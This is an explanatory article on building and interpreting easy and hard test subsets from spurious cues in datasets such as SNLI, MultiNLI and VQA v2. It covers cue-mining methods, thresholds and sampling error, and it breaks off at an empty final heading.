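# Easy and hard test subsets built from spurious cues: construction, interpretation and pitfalls

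## What is a spurious cue, and why split a test set by it?

A spurious cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label in a dataset but does not determine it under the task's definition. For example, in several widely used collections of sentence pairs, a sentence containing "no" usually carries the label "contradiction", so a program that checks only for that word will often be right. Machine-learning models pick up whatever regularities their training data contain, and a high test score doesn't show which of them a model has used. One way to find out is to split the test set into instances where the cue predicts the correct label and instances where it predicts a wrong one, then score the model on each group.

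Much of the early work on this method concerned natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open, which is labelled "neutral". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." This premise entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock," contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks," and leaves open whether "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."

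The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were shown captions of photos, but not the photos, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs. Because workers wrote one caption of each kind, the three labels are almost equally common, and always guessing the same one is right about a third of the time. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people chose a label. Any label that at least three of the five annotators, including the original writer, agreed on became the gold label, which the benchmark counts as correct even if it is wrong.

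### How writing to order leaves cues

Workers who repeatedly have to invent three sentences about a photo seem to fall back on routines. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and Gururangan and colleagues found "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" among the strong markers of contradiction. Other workers wrote that the person in the photo was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity, or mentioned a cat, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For entailment, the safe approach is to be less specific than the caption, so "dog" becomes "animal", "guitar" becomes "instrument", and an exact number becomes "some" or "at least". For neutral, workers added something the caption does not settle, often a purpose, such as supporting the bamboo seller's family, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". Length is also related to the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with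 12 or more tokens (roughly, words) are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments.

Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. Bowman and colleagues showed workers the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a caption that is definitely true and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as an example of one that might be true. "Outdoors" and "animal" later turned up among the five words most indicative of entailment, and "to catch a stick" is a purpose clause.

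Other cues have no obvious link to the label. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" are labelled "contradiction". Presumably workers often contradicted an outdoor scene by writing that the people in it were indoors playing video games.

Each sentence can still be correct on its own. A worker who contradicts a caption with "not" has followed the instructions. The problem is the distribution of the sentences across the dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people who inspect examples one at a time cannot catch it, because the regularity shows only in aggregate.

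### Labelling hypotheses without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, to predict labels from the hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses contained no cues to the labels, it could have done no better than guess. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres, it got 53.9% on the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label.

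Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently reached much the same result, with 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They tested ten datasets, and their classifier beat the most-common-label rate on six. The largest relative gains came on the two corpora where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. On three of the five datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs, the classifier gave every instance the most common label. One exception to this pattern was a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from older annotations, where the classifier scored 86.6% against a most-common-label rate of 65.4%.

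Language models, like human crowd workers, write hypotheses that contain spurious cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave essentially the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all language models from 2023. They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to label the resulting hypotheses without the premises. It got between 86% and 96% right, compared with 72% on SNLI. In GPT-4's training set of about 134,000 pairs, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times, and hypotheses containing "swimming" are labelled contradiction 92% of the time. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI, so data can contain strong cues even when its labels are mostly correct.

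Researchers use the same check outside NLI. A model shown only part of the input, such as the question without the image, is called a partial-input classifier. A high score from such a model does not always mean that the dataset contains cues. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark with images, without seeing the images. But training a smaller text-only model on some of MMMU's questions and answers barely improved its score on the rest. They attribute most of the success without images to knowledge from pretraining. The same procedure added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos and has the answer "2" for more than half of its counting questions.

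### What makes a cue spurious

Calling a cue spurious requires a judgement about the task, and researchers disagree about how to make it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label, so every label should be equally probable given that word (one third each in NLI). By that standard, even "amazing" is a spurious cue to a positive film review. The word does correlate with positive reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader does not judge the review by it alone.

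Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that single words will correlate with labels in nearly any realistic dataset, so this criterion flags far too many of them. Under a causal definition, a word is spurious if it predicts the label but changing it usually leaves the label the same. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only "pizza" is spurious. Eisenstein argues that no statistic computed from the dataset can distinguish the two words, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the subject.

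Negation, the best-known cue in NLI, fits neither account neatly. Adding "not" to a hypothesis can change its correct label, so negation is not irrelevant in the way "pizza" is. But the rule "negation, therefore contradiction" fails. If the premise is "The fridge is empty", the hypothesis "There is no food in the fridge" contains a negation and follows from it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. Negation can therefore be used to split a test set, because it predicts the label in this dataset in a way that the definition of the task does not require.

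### What an average can hide

The premise-free classifiers showed that cues were available, but not that a model with access to both sentences was using them. Ordinary test accuracy cannot show whether it was, because the test set usually comes from the same collection process as the training set and contains the same cues in similar proportions. Suppose a test set has 1,000 instances, each with exactly one cue, and the cue points to the gold label in 800 of them.

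| Invented example | Instances | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the gold label | 800 | 640 (80%) | 800 (100%) |
| Cue points to another label | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| Whole test set | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

The two models would tie on a leaderboard, but model A makes mistakes at the same rate whatever the cue indicates, while model B has learned only the cue. If the cue were right only half the time in a new test set, and each model's accuracy in each row stayed the same, model A would still score 80% and model B would drop to 50%.

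### Easy, hard and neither

The two upper rows of the table correspond to the two subsets. The easy subset contains the test instances whose gold label agrees with their cues, and the hard subset contains those whose gold label conflicts with them. The easy-hard gap is accuracy on the easy subset minus accuracy on the hard subset, which is 0 points for model A and 100 for model B. "Easy" and "hard" describe only whether the cue agrees with the gold label, so a hard instance may be simple for a person who reads both sentences.

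HypoNLI applies the definitions strictly. Liu and colleagues first extracted from the training data short word sequences, some with gaps, that point strongly to one label. They counted a test instance as easy only if every such pattern in its hypothesis pointed to the gold label, and as hard only if every one pointed to a wrong label. In one easy instance, the premise has two cats playing on a bed and the hypothesis is "The dogs are playing on the bed". The gold label is contradiction, and two patterns point to it: "bed" at the end of a sentence, and "The dogs are" followed by any word and then "on". In one hard instance, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The gold label is entailment, but "no" points to contradiction and "his way" to neutral.

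Many instances belong to neither subset. Some contain no cue, and others are mixed-cue instances, which have at least one cue pointing to the gold label and at least one pointing to a different label. Liu and colleagues excluded mixed-cue instances to make the hard subset more challenging. Their two SNLI subsets together contain 2,087 of roughly 10,000 test pairs, so a model's scores on them cover about a fifth of the benchmark.

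Gururangan and colleagues had split the test sets differently two years earlier, putting every instance in either an easy or a hard subset. Instances that their premise-free classifier labelled correctly were easy and the rest were hard, so about two thirds of SNLI counts as easy. The two methods can sort the same instance differently. A hypothesis with no cue falls outside both of HypoNLI's subsets, but the classifier still has to label it, and a wrong guess makes it hard. We also can't tell from a wrong guess which word misled the classifier, if any word did.

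Evaluators usually read a large gap between easy and hard scores as a sign that the model relies on the cues. InferSent, a sentence encoder from 2017, scored 97.2% on HypoNLI's easy SNLI subset and 58.9% on the hard one. Liu and colleagues took such differences as evidence that researchers had overestimated NLI models.

### Related tests, and the same split under other names

Splitting of this kind only selects from test instances that already exist. Other tests also aim to expose shortcuts, but they change or rearrange the data:

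- Perturbation tests alter existing inputs slightly, as in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which counts a model as consistent only if it labels every variant of an input correctly.
- Challenge sets consist of new items: for HANS, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, half of which defeat rules such as "a premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words".
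- Re-splitting redraws the line between training and test data, for instance by training on short sentences and testing on long ones, as Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, did.

Selecting subsets from an existing test set takes little effort and keeps the sentences that people actually wrote, with their original labels. However, it lacks the control of a perturbation test, which compares two versions of the same sentence. The easy and hard subsets contain different sentences, which may differ in more than the cue. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that no single split is right and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

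The same division appears elsewhere under other names. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) divides a test set of UK employment tribunal cases into "Leaky" ones, whose text gives away the outcome, and "Clean" ones, and calls the difference in performance the "leakage gap". In image classification, the two groups are called "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting". *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines a bias-aligned image as one that the unintended rule classifies correctly, and a bias-conflicting image as one that it misclassifies. If nearly all the boats in a dataset are on water, a boat on a trailer is bias-conflicting. *BiasEdit* (2026) still uses these terms. It reports accuracy on both groups separately and criticizes earlier work for giving only the bias-conflicting score on some datasets. Image researchers often plant the cue themselves, for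 example by colouring handwritten digits so that colour predicts the digit. Every image then has a single known cue and is either aligned or conflicting, so there is no leftover group like the large one in HypoNLI.

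## How are cues found and attached to test instances?

When researchers add a cue themselves, for example by colouring the digits in an image dataset, they know the cue in advance. In text that people wrote, they first have to find the cues and then work out which test instances each one applies to. Three test sets illustrate the main ways of doing this. HypoNLI uses a list of word patterns, SNLI-hard uses the mistakes of a classifier, and VQA-CE, which tests models that answer questions about images, uses mined rules that combine words with objects.

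### Word patterns in HypoNLI

Liu and colleagues write H(M, t, λ) for a set of patterns that each point to a label. M is the maximum length of a pattern, t is the maximum distance between two consecutive words in it, and λ is the threshold. For a pattern b and a label l, they compute the pattern-label probability from the training hypotheses:

p(l|b) = count(b, l) / count(b)

Here count(b) is the number of training instances whose hypothesis contains b, and count(b, l) is the number of those with label l. The pattern enters the set if this share exceeds λ for some label. One pattern from SNLI is "A # # outdoors .", where # stands for any word, so it would match "A man is outdoors." Its length is 3, counting the full stop as a word, and the distance between "A" and "outdoors" is 2. The label is entailment for 95.9% of the training hypotheses that contain this pattern. Capitalization also affects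 the probability of contradiction, which is 95.8% for "No" at the start of a sentence and 82.7% for "no" elsewhere.

By default, M and t are both 3. Liu and colleagues also tried 4 and 5 but saw little change, because the default setting covered 95.4% of the patterns they found with M = t = 5 and λ = 0.5.

A pattern also needs a support of at least 50 training instances. A pattern that occurs only once always scores 100%, because its single instance has only one label. Patterns with a few occurrences can also score 100% by chance. If the three labels are equally common and unrelated to the pattern, five occurrences will all have the same label one time in 81, and half a million sentences contain an enormous number of rare word sequences. With 50 occurrences, chance practically never produces a share above 80%.

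The hypothesis "The dogs are playing on the bed" from the previous section contains two patterns on the list. "bed ." points to contradiction with a probability of 83.2%, and "The dogs are # on" with 82.9%. Both exceed the 0.8 threshold for the SNLI subsets. For MultiNLI, where the probabilities are generally lower, Liu and colleagues used 0.7 to keep the subsets from becoming too small. The gold label is also contradiction, since the premise describes cats, so the instance goes into the easy subset. Only the hypothesis is searched for patterns, so if the premise had described two dogs playing on the bed, the same two patterns would still point to contradiction, but the gold label would be entailment and the instance would be hard.

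In this example, "The dogs are # on" has four words, one more than the default M allows, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why. Anyone who rebuilds the list from the published definition may therefore get a slightly different list.

The same search also serves as a check when run on premises. No pattern in the premises of SNLI or MultiNLI reaches a probability of 0.5 for any label, as expected, because each premise was paired with one hypothesis for each label.

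Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the patterns alone. It labelled 64.4% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 60.2% for single words and 67.2% for fastText, which reads the whole hypothesis. The patterns therefore capture most of the information fastText can use to predict labels. However, this classifier used every pattern above λ = 0.5, a much longer list than the one that defines the subsets.

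### Classifier errors in SNLI-hard

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText on hypotheses without their premises and defined hard instances as the test instances it mislabelled, so they did not need a list of cues. On SNLI this gives about 3,200 hard instances, roughly ten times HypoNLI's 327. Two other classifiers that did not use premises reached similar accuracy, though they may not have made the same mistakes.

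To see which words such a classifier could be using, Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words for each label by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. To keep rare words from dominating the ranking, Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the statistics by adding 100 to each word's count for each label. A word that occurs 10 times, always in contradictions, then has a count of 110 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, so contradiction's share is only 35%. The share is 85% if the word occurs 1,000 times, always in contradictions.

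The ranking did not affect which instances were hard. It also explains only part of the classifier's success, since none of the top five words for contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier has to combine many cues that are each rare or weak.

A classifier can also pick up a pattern that no word list would contain. One of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, FN+, consists of sentences in which software replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase. Some replacements produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations", which the dataset labels "not entailed". Few frequent words in FN+ are strongly tied to a label, yet the premise-free classifier was 61.1% accurate, compared with 57.5% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand and suspected that the classifier was detecting bad grammar.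 Among the entailed hypotheses, 88% of those it labelled correctly were grammatical, compared with 68% of those it got wrong. Among the non-entailed hypotheses, the figures were 20% and 38%.

A premise-free classifier can also learn more than spurious cues. In another dataset, one correctly judged "Experts were sentient" to be true and "The campaign was sentient" to be false, which Poliak and colleagues attribute to background knowledge about the words. The classifier's errors therefore separate instances that can be guessed without the premise from those that can't, but some can be guessed for legitimate reasons, such as background knowledge.

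A recent audit of a fake-news dataset, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), applies the same idea with classifiers that see only the metadata.

### Mined rules in VQA-CE

A premise-free classifier misses any cue that depends on both parts of the input. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for such cues in VQA v2, a large dataset of questions and answers about photographs. They proceeded in four steps:

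1. An object detector labels the things in each photo. Each training example then becomes a row of yes-or-no indicators, one for each of about 13,000 question words, 1,600 object labels and 3,000 answers.
2. An algorithm finds "frequent itemsets", combinations of indicators that occur together in at least about eight training examples.
3. Each itemset that includes an answer becomes a rule. For example, the set of "what", "sport", a racket in the image and the answer "tennis" becomes what + sport + racket → tennis.
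4. A filter removes rules that are right less than 30% of the time. If several rules have the same conditions, it keeps only the most accurate. It also drops a rule that adds conditions to a shorter one with the same answer but is less accurate.

A rule's support is the number of examples that meet its conditions, whatever their answer, and its confidence is the share of those examples for which the rule's answer is right. The tennis rule has a support of 667 and a confidence of 98.05% in the training set. In the validation set, which Dancette and colleagues used for testing, it applies to 291 examples and is right for 98.97% of them, leaving three exceptions. In one, the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the answer is soccer, although the photo shows a racket.

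Requiring a rule to be right at least 30% of the time is useful when there are 3,000 possible answers, because random guessing would do far worse. The same minimum would be useless in NLI, where guessing is right a third of the time.

About 1.12 million rules survived the filter. Roughly 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the remaining million or so combine the two. Dancette and colleagues sorted the validation set by applying to each example every rule whose conditions it met. They called an example easy if at least one of those rules gave the right answer, and a counterexample (their term for a hard instance) if all of them were wrong. This definition of easy is looser than HypoNLI's, which requires all cues to agree with the gold label.

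The rules depend on an object detector, which can make mistakes. In one counterexample, it labelled a scooter as a skateboard, so the example matched a skateboarding rule that should not have applied. Dancette and colleagues repeated the analysis using object labels from the COCO image dataset instead of the detector's. The number of counterexamples rose by about 1%, from 63,298 to 63,925, though some individual examples could have changed subsets without much effect on the total.

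### What each method can see and explain

| | HypoNLI | SNLI-hard | VQA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Hypothesis | Hypothesis | Question and image |
| Form of a cue | A few words in order, possibly with gaps | Any mix of words and word pairs | A set of words and objects, in any order |
| Names the cue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test instances in neither subset | About 79% | None | 1.6% |

A reader can check a named cue such as "bed ." by judging whether it is spurious, counting how often it predicts the correct label in the test set, or editing it out of a sentence. None of these checks works on a classifier's error, which may not involve a cue at all. This may be one reason all six models that Liu and colleagues tested on SNLI did worse on HypoNLI's hard subset than on SNLI-hard. InferSent, for instance, scored 69.3% on SNLI-hard, about 10 points more than on HypoNLI's hard subset.

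Naming cues has the disadvantage that someone must decide in advance what form they can take. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, object that hand-made heuristics depend on guesswork and can miss subtler cues related to meaning. They propose using a trained model's internal representation of each sentence to group similar hypotheses into 50 clusters, then looking for clusters in which one label is unusually common. This yields a group of similar sentences that a person can read, although it does not name the cue.

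Neither NLI method can detect a cue that lies in the relation between the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the labels were equally common, "every word is in the premise" would indicate entailment with a probability of about 96%. That is well above HypoNLI's threshold, but no pattern drawn from the hypothesis alone can express it. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) accordingly puts HypoNLI and SNLI-hard in one category and tests of word overlap, such as HANS, in another. It also describes a selection method that can catch some of these cues. A simple classifier uses words from both sentences, including pairs with one word from each, and the test set keeps the instances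 on which those words are most misleading.

The cues a classifier can detect also depend on how good it is. On MultiNLI's new genres, a premise-free version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, labelled 60.4% of instances correctly, compared with 52.3% for fastText. If RoBERTa did the sorting, the hard subset would shrink from about 48% of the instances to 40%.

### Allowing for sample size

Choosing cues requires balancing how strongly a word is tied to a label against how often it occurs. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) notes that ranking by probability alone favours rare word sequences, and uses local mutual information instead. *AmbiFC* (2021), also on fact-checking, gives the formula as p(w, l) × log [ p(l|w) / p(l) ], where w is a pair of adjacent words and l is a label. The first factor gives more weight to pairs that occur often with the label.

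This can overcorrect. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), only one of the 15 highest-scoring word pairs for contradiction in SNLI was an explicit negation, "nobody is". Most were frequent function words with weak links to the label. After the score was changed to use the logarithm of the frequency, all of the top 15 had a probability above 0.85.

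Gardner and colleagues replace such rankings with a significance test. With SNLI's three labels, the share expected by chance is p₀ = 1/3. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences has a given label, the z-statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The z-statistic measures how far the observed share is from one third, in units of the variation expected by chance. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reports that, in its portion of SNLI, the probability of entailment given "activity" is 0.83 and the probability of contradiction given "sleeping" is 0.84. Despite the similar probabilities, their z-statistics are about 7 and 45, because "activity" occurs 47 times and "sleeping" 1,747 times.

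Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words and corrected for the number of tests, so z has to exceed roughly 5. A word with 50 occurrences counts as a cue if about 66% of them have the same label. The threshold falls to 41% for 1,000 occurrences and 36% for 10,000. The test flags many common words that a ranking by PMI would miss, because when labels are equally common, PMI ranks words only by the probability of the label given the word. The two words with the highest z-statistics for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

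Such slight skews seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to ALBERT, a language model from 2019 that others had trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. The average probability ALBERT gave the label was higher for the first group, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A single word is a very unnatural input, as they acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

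The z-statistic is less suited than λ to sorting test instances, because a skew can be statistically significant without being as strong as λ requires. For example, a word may be highly significant as a cue for neutral even if only 36% of the sentences containing it are neutral. The other 64% would go into the "hard" subset, which would then contain most of the sentences with the word. HypoNLI's cues pass both kinds of test, since even a pattern with the minimum support of 50 and a probability of 0.8 has a z-statistic of 7.

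The test also applies to features other than words. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) applied it to the length of the hypothesis, its word overlap with the premise, and the predictions of a classifier given only the hypothesis. Treating those predictions as a feature makes it possible to compute a z-statistic even for a cue that nobody can name.

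### Why cues should come from the training data

If cues were drawn from the test set, the gold labels that define the cues would also decide whether each instance agrees with them. SNLI has about 56 times as many training pairs as test pairs, so a pattern that just meets the minimum support of 50 in the training set would occur about once in the test set. Its probability there would be 100%, and that one instance would be easy by construction. A model also cannot have learned a regularity that exists only in the test set, so a gap based on one would not show what the model learned in training.

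It is safer to find cues in the training data and then check them on other data. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* reports that in the fact-checking dataset FEVER, claims containing "only ever" are refuted 86% of the time in the training set and 82% in the development set. By contrast, *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which introduces a dataset of claims that people wrote in a game, found no word pair that strongly predicted the label in both its training and development sets. Ranking the word pairs in either set still produces a top ten, but those pairs look random.

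Dancette and colleagues criticize earlier work for mining rules from the validation set, and mined their own from the training set. However, they chose the minimum support and minimum confidence that gave the best accuracy on the validation set, the same data they then sorted. Two thresholds can leak far less information than a million rules, but choosing them on held-out training data would have avoided the problem.

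In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose cues from training examples with the labels removed. Each cue is a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input. They then split a sample of the training data in two, test each cue for a link to a label on one part, correcting for the number of tests, and keep the cue only if the link is also significant on the held-out part. Because the cues are code, anyone who runs them on a test set gets the same sorting. To see whether models trained on MultiNLI use such cues, Ravuru and Srivastava removed each of ten cues from sentences while preserving the correct label. Predictions changed in the expected direction for nine of the cues in BERT, but for only six in RoBERTa.

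## How does the threshold decide the size of each subset?

In HypoNLI, a test instance can enter the easy or hard subset only if its hypothesis contains a pattern whose pattern-label probability exceeds the threshold λ. Raising λ leaves fewer patterns, so fewer instances contain one. The remaining patterns predict the label correctly more often, and the hard subset consists of the instances where they fail, so it shrinks faster than the easy subset.

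Suppose 5,000 test instances each contain exactly one cue. In a fifth of them, the cue is one that is right 55% of the time, in another fifth 65%, and so on up to 95%.

| Invented example: λ | Easy | Hard | Hard share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 3,200 | 800 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 2,550 | 450 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 950 | 50 | 5% |

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the easy subset to about a quarter of its size and the hard subset to a twenty-fifth.

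Real hypotheses often contain several patterns, so subset sizes change less regularly with λ. Raising λ can even add an instance to a subset, because an instance with two conflicting cues stops being mixed when the weaker cue falls below the threshold. The overall effect of λ is still large. When Liu and colleagues deleted every instance that contained a cue from SNLI's training data, about 67% of the data remained at λ = 0.8 but only 4% at λ = 0.5. (The shares without a cue were somewhat higher, because they also deleted some instances to keep the labels balanced.) The easy and hard examples quoted earlier, about the dogs on the bed and the man with the toilet seat, contain no pattern with a probability above 83.2%, so neither would be in a subset at λ = 0.85.

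A small change in λ can greatly change the size of the subsets if it affects a common word. Proebsting and Poliak listed the single words that indicate a label with a probability of at least 0.8 in NLI data written by language models. In the data from Mistral 7B, the capitalized word "The" indicates contradiction with a probability of 0.81 and occurs 38,491 times in about 134,000 training pairs. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.82 would remove this cue, which occurs in perhaps a quarter of the hypotheses.

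The threshold also affects which labels have cues. Among the MultiNLI patterns that occur in at least 200 training hypotheses, the strongest that Liu and colleagues list for entailment is "It # possible", at 71.7%, compared with 93.6% for neutral and 92.4% for contradiction. With SNLI's threshold of 0.8, entailment would have only rare cues, if any, and the easy subset would contain few entailments. The lower MultiNLI threshold of 0.7 gives entailment at least one fairly common cue and also keeps the subsets from becoming too small.

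### The sizes of HypoNLI's subsets

Liu and colleagues print the sizes of their "easy and hard sets" as 327/1760, 410/1032 and 371/1085, but the first number in each pair must be the hard subset. In the printed order, SNLI's cues would point to the gold label in only 16% of the instances in the two subsets. That is worse than guessing, although the same cues were right more than 80% of the time in the training data. The follow-up paper by Liu and colleagues on debiasing strategies also gives the size of the hard subset for MultiNLI's new genres as 0.37 thousand, which matches 371. The corrected sizes are:

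| Test data | λ | Easy | Hard | Easy share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.8 | 1,760 | 327 | 84% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 0.7 | 1,032 | 410 | 72% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 0.7 | 1,085 | 371 | 75% |

About 85% of MultiNLI instances are in neither subset, an even larger share than on SNLI, despite MultiNLI's lower threshold. SNLI's hard subset is only about 3% of its 9,824 test instances, so it has little influence on the overall score. If InferSent had labelled every hard SNLI instance correctly, instead of 58.9% of them, its accuracy on the whole test set would have risen by only 1.4 points.

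### Sampling error

A score on 327 instances is also imprecise, since a different sample of hard instances would have given a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share p̂ of n independent instances right, the usual standard error is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For InferSent's 58.9% on 327 instances, the standard error is 2.7 points and the interval runs from about 54% to 64%. The interval around its easy score of 97.2% is only ±0.8 points, because the easy subset is larger and the score is close to 100%.

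The easy-hard gap is 38.3 points, with a 95% interval of about ±5.4, so it is clearly not due to sampling error alone. Because the two subsets contain different instances, the standard error of the gap is √(SE²easy + SE²hard). Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the hard subset.

Comparisons between models are less secure. DAM, a model from 2016, scored 62.1% on the same hard subset, 3.2 points more than InferSent, which is a difference of about 10 instances. Because both models labelled the same sentences, they should be compared only on the instances that one got right and the other got wrong. If there were more than about 30 of these, a net difference of 10 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. There could easily be that many, since each model makes well over 100 errors. Training each model several times and averaging the scores would not solve this, because every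 run would be tested on the same 327 instances.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many instances. Narrowing InferSent's interval to ±2 points would take about 2,300 hard instances. An advantage of sorting instances by a classifier's errors is that it yields enough hard ones, about 3,200 in SNLI-hard.

At higher thresholds, the hard subset could become so small that the standard formula fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula breaks down completely if a model gets every question right, because the standard error is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,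 which with z = 1.96 is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of 84% to 100% for a model that gets 20 out of 20 hard instances right, but it makes almost no difference for InferSent's score on 327 instances.

These formulas all assume that the instances are independent. If many hard instances contain the same pattern, a model that has learned that pattern may get most of them wrong together, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a correction for groups of related questions but find that it also gives unreliable intervals when there is little data.

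### Patterns that pass the threshold by chance

The list of cues has a sampling error of its own. A pattern's observed probability in the training data is only an estimate of its true rate, meaning the share it would reach if the same workers wrote an unlimited number of sentences. A pattern with HypoNLI's minimum support of 50 needs 41 occurrences with the same label to exceed 0.8. The binomial distribution gives the chance of this for different true rates:

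| True rate | Chance of passing with 50 occurrences | Chance of passing with 500 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 44% | 48% |
| 85% | 79% | over 99% |

A pattern with a true rate of 75% thus passes about one time in six if it has the minimum support. There may also be far more weak patterns than strong ones. Suppose 600 patterns have a true rate of 75% and 100 have a true rate of 85%, and each occurs 50 times. About 98 of the weaker patterns and 79 of the stronger ones would pass, so most of the patterns on the list would have true rates below the threshold.

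Such patterns are still cues, since 75% is far above the one third expected by chance. But they predict the label correctly less often on new data than in the training data, so they produce more hard instances than λ implies. This may partly explain why the easy share for MultiNLI is only 72% to 75%, barely above the threshold of 0.7, although many of the cues have much higher probabilities in training. Excluding mixed-cue instances also affects that share, so we cannot use it to tell how many patterns passed by chance.

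Chance selection is a bigger problem when words don't need a minimum number of occurrences. When Proebsting and Poliak applied their 0.8 threshold to a portion of SNLI and ranked the words by frequency, the top ten for entailment included "balances", with 11 occurrences, and "consuming", with 10. Only two of the ten, "Humans" and "least", occur at least 50 times. But in the GPT-4 data, even the tenth word for entailment occurs 976 times, so chance selection is hardly an issue.

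More training data would reduce this error but would not remove the cues. In Gardner and colleagues' model of biased writing, people think of a sentence containing a given word and discard it with probability r if it has an unwanted label. With two equally common labels, the wanted label then has a probability of 1/(2 − r) given the word, however much data they collect. With three equally common labels, the probability is 1/(3 − 2r). Under this model, a word in SNLI, which has three labels, reaches 0.8 only if people discard seven out of eight sentences in which it has an unwanted label. A threshold of 0.8 therefore misses many cues that come from milder bias.

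### VQA-CE's much lower threshold

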